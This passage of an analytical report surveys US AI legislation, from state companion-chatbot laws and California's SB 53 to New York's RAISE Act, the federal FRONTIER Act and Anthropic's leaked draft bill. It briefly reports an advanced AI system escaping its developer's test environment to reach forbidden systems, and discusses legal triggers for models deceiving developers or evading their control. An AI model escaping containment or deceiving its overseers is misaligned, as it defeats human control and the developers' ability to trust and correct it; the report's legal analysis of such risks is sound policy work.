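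A company would not need to know anyone's age, though, to follow the disclosure and crisis referral rules if they applied to every user. The privacy objection is harder to answer for rules that the state can impose only to protect children, such as those on sexual content, because adults have a constitutional right to much of that material.

Even if the law covered her, somebody would have to enforce it. The Transparency Coalition argued in March that Hawaii should allow private lawsuits, as California, Washington and Oregon had, and said that technology companies had been neutral on the issue in those states. In Hawaii, Google asked for the removal of a clause that it thought created a right to sue. Companies usually argue that private suits encourage frivolous claims. But Hawaii's consumer protection office had asked for $450,000 to hire a technologist, a lawyer and an investigator to enforce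 the bill, and the Act provides no money. The negotiators removed the first draft's cap on penalties of $1 million per operator, which could cost companies more.

### The People-First Chatbot Bill

In January 2026, the Consumer Federation of America, the privacy group EPIC and the children's advocacy group Fairplay published their own template, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026). According to the Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, more than 70 organisations endorsed the template, ranging from National Nurses United and Oxfam America to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation.

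The bill treats chatbots as products that can be defective. It covers any automated system that simulates conversation, for users of all ages and with no exemption for built-in assistants. Users would see a notice that the chatbot is not human before it produces any output, every hour after that, and whenever they ask. Companies could not sell chat logs or use them to target advertising. They would need an adult's consent to train models on that person's conversations, and could not train on minors' conversations. Each month they would have to assess their chatbots for risks of harm, using measures set by the attorney general.

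The model bill requires a parent's consent before a company processes a child's chat log, but leaves the age blank for legislators to fill in, with 13 and 18 as the suggested options. If they choose 13, the girl on the search page would be just too old for this protection.

Users could sue over the privacy and disclosure rules. A court could award $5,000 for each privacy violation and $5,000 in total for all disclosure violations, or the user's actual losses if they were higher. The liability section would also make a company liable for any injury it caused a user through the chatbot, even if the company took all reasonable care in designing it.

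That last rule would be hard on small firms. The People-First bill applies to anyone who creates, distributes or makes available a chatbot, so it would cover a shop that puts one on its website as well as the company that trained the underlying model. Aidgentic, a small automation company with a Hawaii phone number, objected to the much milder SB 3001, arguing that businesses that build on someone else's model can't fix flaws inside it. The People-First bill would let an injured person sue either company, which helps the injured person but gives the shop a reason not to offer a chatbot. Legislators could have limited the liability rule to companies that control the underlying model.

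The People-First bill's influence is hard to trace in the laws that states have passed. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) found that the eleven laws enacted by June and Hawaii's pending bill had the same basic structure, with a short set of duties towards all users and a further set towards minors, whereas the People-First bill gives nearly all its protections to everyone. Winters and colleagues also reused wording from existing laws and bills wherever possible, so a sentence found in both their bill and a later statute may come from an older source. Counting copied sentences is therefore less reliable here than it was for Workday's model bill.

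In *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, the consumer group Public Citizen also offers legislators a model bill and help passing it, and rates the states' bills by how well they protect minors. Jaisimha told the Hawaii committee that the Transparency Coalition had worked with lawmakers in several states, including California and New York. This shows that the coalition had access to legislators, but not that any of them used its wording.

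### OpenAI and Common Sense Media in California

Californians can pass laws by ballot initiative, and the legislature usually can't amend those laws unless voters approve or the initiative allows it. Anyone with the money to qualify a measure for the ballot therefore has a strong position in talks with legislators. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, whose founder had dismissed SB 243, jointly proposed an initiative on children's safety with AI, then halted it and left the matter to the legislature.

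According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 1119 and AB 2023 sought to "build on the framework proposed in the initiative". The bills' subjects included age checks, risk assessments, content limits, privacy, audits and enforcement. The analysis describes SB 1119 as "author-sponsored", meaning that it had no official outside sponsor. Both descriptions can be accurate, but someone who checked only for a sponsor would not have learned that a chatbot company had helped write the framework.

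Steve Padilla, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks authored the bill, according to *A Victory for Children* (Office of Senator Steve Padilla). The Transparency Coalition and Mothers Against Media Addiction supported it, while other supporters, including Children Now and Encode, wanted it strengthened. The legislature passed it as Adam's Law at the end of its 2026 session. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported on 10 September that Newsom had signed a package of child safety bills that included limits on chatbot sessions.

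Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* lists the main terms of Adam's Law and gives a date of 1 July 2027. Before a company offers a new or substantially changed companion chatbot in California, it must assess the risks to minors and document the result. It must also submit to independent child safety audits, restoring a kind of outside check that was dropped from SB 243 a year earlier. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children can sue if they suffer actual harm, so a child who had only missed a warning would find it difficult to sue.

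OpenAI therefore took part in drafting a framework that led to stricter rules than California already had. Its motives may have been mixed. The company was facing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, and a rule it had helped to shape presumably suited it better than one written by its opponents. Audits and documented risk assessments also cost a small competitor proportionally more than they cost OpenAI. But the law went through committees and amendments and gave the public a safeguard that the industry had resisted in 2025, so it is a weak example of regulatory capture.

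### The enacted laws

The table lists the eleven state laws that Eichen and Leong counted by June 2026, plus Hawaii's, which the governor approved on 14 July as Act 248. The notice requirements come from Gluck and Fryc's tracker. The table omits California's second law.

| State and bill | Chatbots covered | Notice to adults that it is an AI | Notice to minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Narrower | General notice | Every 3 hours |
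| Colorado HB 1263 | Broadest | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Narrower | Every 3 hours | Hourly |
| Georgia SB 540 | Narrower | Every 3 hours | Hourly |
| Hawaii SB 3001 | Narrower | General notice | Hourly |
| Idaho SB 1297 | Broadest | General notice | Every 3 hours |
| Iowa SF 2417 | Broadest | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours |
| Nebraska LB 525 | Broadest | General notice | Every 3 hours |
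| New York S 3008C | Narrower | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Narrower | General notice | General notice; break reminder every 3 hours |
| Rhode Island SB 2195 | Narrower | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours |
| Washington HB 2225 | Narrower | Every 3 hours | Hourly |

The broadest definition in Eichen and Leong's classification covers any conversational AI service that is open to the public and mainly simulates human conversation. Three of the four states that adopted it, Colorado, Idaho and Nebraska, are among the six that Transformer had grouped together. So bills that critics called weak now have the broadest enacted definitions. The exemptions matter as much as the definition, though, because a bill can define its scope to include every chatbot and then exempt those inside a search page.

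Washington's narrower definition covers chatbots that give human-like responses and are designed to sustain a relationship over several conversations. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, warns that the law could still cover an ordinary company that uses a chatbot to build brand loyalty. Washington also lets people sue, so a retailer there may face more legal risk from a friendly shopping assistant than a large AI company faces in Hawaii from an assistant in its search page.

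Connecticut's SB 5 was the work of James Maroney, whose multi-state group had helped carry Connecticut's earlier AI bill to Colorado. Both Democratic and Republican states require reminders every three hours. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) gave New York and Washington as Democratic examples, and Republican-led Iowa and Georgia have the same requirement.

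By August 2026 the US House of Representatives had passed the KIDS Act, which would require three-hour reminders for all users, and two other federal chatbot bills had cleared committees. Google had defended the three-hour interval in Hawaii, saying it would avoid "an unworkable patchwork" of state laws. Four of the twelve states have nevertheless chosen one hour for minors.

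## Company safety policies, frontier AI laws and Anthropic's draft federal bill

AI companies complain most loudly about a patchwork of state laws when the laws concern "frontier" models, the most capable ones. These laws deal with rare and very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. They mainly require companies to publish a safety policy and follow it, a requirement legislators took from documents the companies had first written for themselves.

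### Voluntary policies and the Seoul pledge

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy described dangerous abilities that a future model might have, tests to detect them, and the safeguards Anthropic would need before it continued training or released such a model. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would pause. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The first two policies focused on enormous disasters. Anthropic's examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI used the same dollar figure.

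At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. Each company promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that stated what level of risk it would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. Nobody could enforce these promises, and several signatories had published no policy when the Paris summit opened. But the pledge gave legislators a public, industry-signed statement of what a safety policy should contain.

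### SB 1047, the stricter bill that failed

California's legislature was already considering a tougher version, SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced in February 2024. Its co-sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. In California, co-sponsors are outside organisations that formally back a bill and often help to write it, so safety advocates had a part in the text from the beginning.

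SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, much as the largest companies said they already did. The bill also went well beyond the voluntary policies. Developers would have had to keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill covered disasters hundreds of times smaller than the ones in the companies' own documents.

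OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic took a middle position. In a July 2024 letter, it asked for "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes, not decide in advance which precautions they must take. Deterrence is difficult to rely on because no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, and the people it killed would gain nothing from a lawsuit. Wiener accepted part of Anthropic's request. The August amendments dropped a proposed state agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had happened. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

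Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He argued that it might reassure the public while missing smaller but dangerous systems.

### The governor's experts and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. The leaders of the resulting working group were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. They released a draft report in March 2025 and a final one in June. They recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices and report incidents, that outsiders check those practices, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns.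 Responding to the draft, Anthropic welcomed the emphasis on transparency, which it called a potentially "low-cost, high-impact" way to gather evidence about a new technology.

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a modest bill on whistleblowers and public computing resources. In July, a few weeks after the final report, he added duties based on its recommendations. Encode and Economic Security California Action returned as co-sponsors, and a newer group, the Secure AI Project, joined them. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after he vetoed its predecessor.

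SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides when a model has become dangerous, how it responds, and how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The law also requires a report on each new frontier model, gives companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and protects whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

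Anthropic endorsed SB 53, writing that it would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft among those companies. This was a reasonable argument for the bill, since a voluntary policy is easiest to abandon when a competitor gets ahead. It also means the law required little new of the companies it covered. Other parts of the industry still opposed it, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies satisfy state law by following federal or European arrangements.

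SB 53 left out the parts of SB 1047 that could have stopped a release. It has no general duty of care, shutdown requirement or ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote.

SB 53 is even weaker than the Seoul pledge in one respect. In Seoul, companies promised not to deploy a model whose risks they couldn't control. SB 53 instead requires a company to describe how it decides whether to deploy a model, and then to follow that process. A company could publish a policy of releasing models whose risks it can't control and still comply with the law, though the public reaction would probably be severe. It can also replace a strict policy with a looser one if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Like any law that enforces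 what a company writes about itself, SB 53 makes it safer to promise less, because breaking a promise carries a penalty. A careful lawyer might therefore advise replacing "we will test every month" with "we test regularly".

### How New York's RAISE Act came to resemble SB 53

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California had passed SB 53. The bill, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million, and $30 million for repeated violations. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark complained that some of the bill's key definitions were too broad and unclear. Leading the Future,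 a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, later picked Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators had agreed to replace much of its text. The amending bill, A9449, takes its definition of "catastrophic risk" from California. It also has a section headed "Loss of equity", which corresponds to SB 53's rule that a fall in a company's share value doesn't count as damage. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and lowered the top fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the amended Act.

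New York's amended Act is still stricter than California's law in some ways. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days California allows, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The Act also has sections on rulemaking and on disclosures by large developers. Its supporters lost the most restrictive duty but gained a regulator that can add detail later, a power mostly missing from California's law.

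Legislative texts in Illinois and Massachusetts share California's definition of catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model" will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to create a weapon or escaping its developer's control. Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* uses the same definitions in the same order and repeats a sentence from SB 53's findings about developers taking "due care". A second Illinois bill, SB 3261, shares the definitions. Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562* also copies SB 53's title. These matches are good evidence of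 text reuse.

Nobody involved has given a convincing reason for choosing 50 people rather than 20 or 200. The number matters little in SB 53, where it mainly determines which risks a company must write about, but much more in the federal proposals, which use it to decide when the government may switch a model off.

### The case for one federal rule

Companies argue that because they train a model once and release it nationwide, a single federal law makes more sense than fifty states requiring fifty kinds of safety report. Legislators who support them add that national security is a federal responsibility and that conflicting rules could slow American companies competing with China.

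For frontier models, though, the predicted patchwork of conflicting state laws had mostly not appeared. California and New York define the central terms similarly, and a company can meet both states' incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. California's SB 53 also allows the state's emergency office to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reporting. Companies worry more that a state might go further, as New York's legislature tried to do before Hochul intervened. A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Companies generally want a ceiling, but that makes the content of the federal law especially important, because states cannot make up for what it leaves out.

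The first attempt at a federal limit on state AI laws came in 2025, when Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, with almost no federal rules in their place. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei opposed the proposal. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies although no federal law required them to, and that he proposed a national transparency standard. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the budget bill.

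President Trump then tried to get part of the same result without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up the task force that challenges state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws the department considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. It also directed two federal agencies to consider steps that might displace state rules, and asked the president's advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would spare state laws on child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned. The order's main effect on the states was to make new laws riskier to pass and more expensive to defend.

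### From a three-year freeze to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the largest developers. The draft also drew on state laws it would have overridden. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, it applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the same threshold as SB 53, and required them to publish a "frontier AI framework".

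Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the bipartisan draft bill within hours and that unions and consumer advocates attacked it. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Obernolte and Trahan took the frontier part out, rewrote it and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. One of them, Scott Peters, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the first draft, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026).

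The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats SB 53's central sentence nearly word for word, requiring a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The bill also adds provisions that SB 53 lacks. A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, so a company could not comply by promising very little. An outside auditor would check every year whether the company had followed its framework. The biggest developers would also need a verifier, a private organisation licensed by Commerce, to judge at least every six months whether the framework itself was good enough.

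| Text | Companies with the main duties | Size of harm | Time to report an incident | Highest fines | Yearly outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Mass casualties or $500 million | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training; 30% for repeats | Yes |
| SB 53 (2025) | Frontier developers with yearly revenue over $500 million | Over 50 people or $1 billion | 15 days | $1 million per violation | No |
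| RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier developers with yearly revenue over $500 million | Over 50 people or $1 billion | 72 hours | $1 million; $3 million for repeats | No |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Frontier developers with revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending, both over three years | Over 50 people or $1 billion | 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day | Yes |

The audits in the last column differ in purpose. SB 1047's auditor would have checked compliance with the statute, including its duty to take reasonable care, while the FRONTIER Act's yearly auditor checks compliance with the company's own framework. The licensed verifier assesses whether that framework is adequate, but only for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

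The change in who is covered matters for newer laboratories. One that had spent $2 billion in three years and earned $60 million would not have SB 53's main duties but would have the FRONTIER Act's. A profitable software company that trained one very large model cheaply might have SB 53's duties but not the FRONTIER Act's. Spending is probably the better guide to danger, since a laboratory can build a powerful model long before it sells much. One defect of the bill is that it allows the Under Secretary to raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not to lower them. If better methods make it possible to build a dangerous model with less computing power, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover it.

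The treatment of incidents also improved. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act list the same four kinds of incident, including theft of model weights and loss of control over a model. SB 53 counts those two only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, a condition the FRONTIER Act drops. Representative Erin Houchin, one of the Act's sponsors, said that in the week the bill came out, an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's test environment and reached systems it was never supposed to touch. If nobody was hurt, SB 53 would normally require a report only if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have had three days to report a loss of control, and each day of delay after that could have cost it $1 million.

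In return, states would lose the power to make their own rules on three subjects: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules. SB 53's protections for whistleblowers would probably survive, because they fall outside the three subjects.

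This override covers much less than the June draft's freeze, but it has no end date. Its wording is also less clear than the sponsors' summary suggests. The bill forbids states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. If "new" means additional to the federal duties, California might still be able to enforce SB 53's framework requirement, because the federal one is nearly identical. If it means any obligation created by the state, SB 53 loses most of its force. The sponsors clearly intend the second meaning, and deleting "new" would remove the ambiguity.

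### The draft Anthropic took to Congress

Anthropic published proposals for advanced AI in June 2026, saying it was "time to go beyond transparency" to binding rules. At the time, the company was fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk and preparing to sell shares to the public (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Anthropic wanted state laws to stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's proposals, according to Quartz (2026).

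Some congressional offices wanted to see how this would look as a bill, and Anthropic wrote one. Outsiders had drafted a complete federal AI bill before. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, announced one in April 2024 and published its text, and Mowshowitz examined it in *RTFB*. Anthropic instead gave its draft confidentially to a small number of offices, and most people learned of it only when Politico published it on 16 October 2026.

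An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the June proposals, which the company had been promoting to federal and state lawmakers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

**The threshold.** Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act uses the same two numbers and also requires the risk to be imminent, but it covers more causes, including chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and serious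 crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. If a model was helping a group make nerve gas, Commerce could act under the FRONTIER Act, but under Anthropic's draft it would have to argue that the model had evaded its developer's controls, which might not be true.

The two texts differ most in who makes the decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order that binds the company on receipt, without prior notice if the danger is too urgent. The company can ask for a hearing before Commerce itself, which must decide within 30 days. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. After that, the Secretary needs a written finding to issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable. A federal court in Washington can review the decision only after a final order, unless the company argues that the law itself is unconstitutional, and the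 judge can overturn it only for reasons such as being arbitrary or unlawful.

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would first have to persuade a judge in the same federal court to stop the model. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports an objection from Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A sensible judge would consider that harm anyway, but the developer's lawyers could argue that it matters less because the statute doesn't mention it.

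Anthropic's preference for a judge is understandable. Forty-five days without independent review is a long time for a company that sells access to one family of models. A Secretary of Commerce could also abuse the power to punish a company the president disliked, and Anthropic had reason to take that risk seriously because it was already in a dispute with the administration. Courts can also act quickly in an emergency. But a judge with no technical staff and no background on the case would have to decide whether a model was about to help cause a disaster, and the model would stay available until the judge was convinced. Congress could address both concerns by letting Commerce act alone for a few days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer.

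Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act both stop other parts of the federal government from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Critics objected to this clause in Anthropic's draft, but the FRONTIER Act's version explicitly binds the president too. It covers only actions taken substantially because of that risk, so officials could still restrict a model for another stated reason.

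Under both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act, private organisations would examine the companies and their models. Anthropic's draft would have them register with Commerce and let them certify their own qualifications. The FRONTIER Act would require them to get a licence by showing that they were independent of the AI industry and that their methods were adequate. Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored it.

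Anthropic's draft would let a company pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule for its yearly auditors, and developers would also hire their own licensed verifiers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, predicted that under Anthropic's draft evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". An evaluator that found more problems would lose customers to one that found fewer, even if nobody paid for a particular result. Licensing would limit this harm under the FRONTIER Act because the Commerce Department could remove the worst evaluators from the market, a power it would not have under Anthropic's draft.

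Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The FRONTIER Act starts the 72 hours when the verifier reaches its conclusion about the danger, and requires it to report sooner if practicable. If a verifier became certain of a danger in the second week of a two-month assessment, the FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours, while the draft, as Politico described it, would allow the evaluator to wait until the assessment was finished. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary issue an order based on the verifier's report, whereas under the draft Commerce would have to build a separate case for the judge.

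**State laws.** According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the same three subjects as the FRONTIER Act, but not state laws on child safety and civil rights. Unlike the Act, the draft was also written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, Hashim reports. Calvin concluded that a court order against a frontier model would probably be harder to get under the draft than under existing law. If he is right, the draft would have left the public with less protection of this kind than having no federal law.

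### Criticism, reply and promised revision

Hashim's most damaging criticism is that the draft would never have allowed Commerce to set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have updated the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing of AI, argued that a law overriding state safety laws should at least create a federal system that could change over time. The draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 a year earlier, in which the company made nearly the same point as Purser, writing that "Regulators should have the ability to update rules as needed" to keep up with the technology.

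Hashim did think the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, on what should happen when a model escapes containment, and on the risks of AI systems that do AI research. These dangers grow fastest as models improve, and a final law could combine Anthropic's text on them with the FRONTIER Act's powers.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied publicly within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement. He said the draft put the company's June ideas into legislative language because policymakers had asked to see them in that form, and that it did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law. Some of the company's ideas, including Amodei's on slowing the pace of development, were too new to have become bill text. Cimino conceded that the wording on state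 laws was "not precise enough," promised to revise it, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepted that a company circulates what it is asking for now, not its ideal law, but he still thought it a bad sign that Anthropic had chosen this text as a starting point as late as September. The history of the state bills supports him. SB 1047 lost its proposed agency before it reached the governor, SB 53 lost its audits, and the RAISE Act lost its ban on risky releases. A bill that starts with a weak power to stop dangerous models is unlikely to gain a stronger one during negotiations with the industry.

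It is less clear whether Anthropic was trying to weaken the FRONTIER Act. Its draft did not replace anything in the bill, and the company may have mainly wanted to protect itself from an administration it had reason to distrust. But a private draft can do harm without bad intentions if a busy congressional office treats it as the responsible company's view of what safety requires. The leak made that less likely, because offices that had received the draft could now also read criticism of it.

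Congress has passed neither text. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no action since. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The current Congress ends two days later, and the FRONTIER Act will lapse then unless both chambers have passed it.

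## American rules that point to outside frameworks and private verifiers

The frontier laws make each company write its own safety framework. Other American rules point companies to a framework written by others, usually a federal agency or an international standards body, and attach some legal consequence to using it. The framework's legal force depends on the clause that names it.

### Three ways to give a framework legal weight

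The mildest clause requires a company to consider the framework when it writes its own policy, but lets the company depart from it. To enforce this duty, an official would have to show that the company had ignored the framework, which is difficult if the policy mentions it.

Under a presumption of reasonable care, a court deciding whether a company was careless assumes that it took enough care if it followed the framework, and the other side has to bring evidence of carelessness. This helps companies less than it seems to, because whoever sues for carelessness normally has to prove it anyway.

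An affirmative defence is stronger. Even if a company is found to have broken the law, it can win the case by proving the facts the defence requires. If it only has to prove that it followed the framework, whoever writes the framework decides how much care the law demands.

### The two documents that legislators cite

In a 2020 law, Congress ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, to develop the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST published two drafts, held workshops, received comments from more than 240 organisations and released the framework in January 2023. The framework is free and voluntary, and it groups the work into four functions: "govern" (who is responsible), "map" (what the system does and whom it could harm), "measure" (how large the risks are) and "manage" (what to do about them). NIST deliberately did not define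 how much risk is acceptable, so a company can follow the whole process, record a serious danger and accept it.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an AI management standard published in December 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Their joint AI committee wrote it. National standards bodies send experts to the committee, many of them employees of technology companies, and then vote on the text. The standard requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assess risks and impacts, audit itself and fix the problems it finds. A company can pay an accredited auditor to certify that it does these things. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, so it does not show that any particular AI system is safe or fair.

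The standard is copyrighted and costs around 200 Swiss francs. An employer can easily afford that, but a rejected job applicant who wants to know whether the employer met the standard has to pay the same price.

### The clauses in Colorado, Texas and Montana

| Law | Outside text | What using it does |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 AI law (repealed) | The "latest version" of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001, an equivalent, or one the attorney general chooses | Helps show that a required risk programme is reasonable; forms part of an affirmative defence |
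| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | The "most recent version" of NIST's supplement on generative AI, or another recognised framework | Forms part of a defence for companies that find a violation through internal review |
| Montana's SB 212 | The "latest version" of NIST's framework, the misnumbered ISO standard, or another recognised framework | Operators must consider it when writing a risk policy |

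None of the three laws protects a company simply for following a framework. Colorado's defence required a company to discover and cure the violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and to comply with a listed framework. Colorado's separate presumption of reasonable care depended on meeting the statute's own duties, such as annual impact assessments.

The Texas act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, began as a bill much like Colorado's and shrank to a short list of bans, mostly on building or using AI with a harmful intent. Only the attorney general can enforce it. A company escapes liability if it discovers a violation through feedback, through testing or by following a state agency's guidelines. It can also do so through internal review, but only then must it "substantially" comply with a framework. The clause is therefore narrower than the safe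 harbour for following NIST that summaries often describe. Read literally, the Texas defence is more generous than Colorado's, because it requires the company to discover the violation but not to cure it.

### A company that follows NIST and still does harm

Suppose an employer uses software to rank 400 job applicants and follows NIST's framework carefully: it names a responsible manager, lists the people the software could harm, and compares results by race and sex every year. It never compares results by age, because the framework calls for examining bias but doesn't specify which groups to compare. The software has learned to give lower scores to people who graduated before 2000, and a 52-year-old applicant ranks 250th.

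Under Colorado's 2024 law, the employer's risk programme would probably have counted as reasonable. But the affirmative defence would have failed if the attorney general had learned of the pattern first, since the employer had not found the problem itself. The employer could have claimed the presumption only if it had also done its impact assessments and given the required notices. Even then, the attorney general could have argued that leaving out age was careless.

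The NIST framework would hardly matter in Texas. The act bans AI systems that a company develops or deploys with the intent to discriminate, and a worse result for one group is not enough to prove intent, so the employer hasn't broken the act and needs no defence. If a manager had deliberately set the tool to reject older people, the employer might be liable, but a complaint from an applicant could count as the feedback that triggers the defence, even if the employer had never read the framework.

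Montana's duty covers only critical infrastructure, so it doesn't apply to hiring. If the AI at a town's water plant added too much chlorine, residents who fell ill could still sue under ordinary law, even if the plant's operator had considered NIST's framework.

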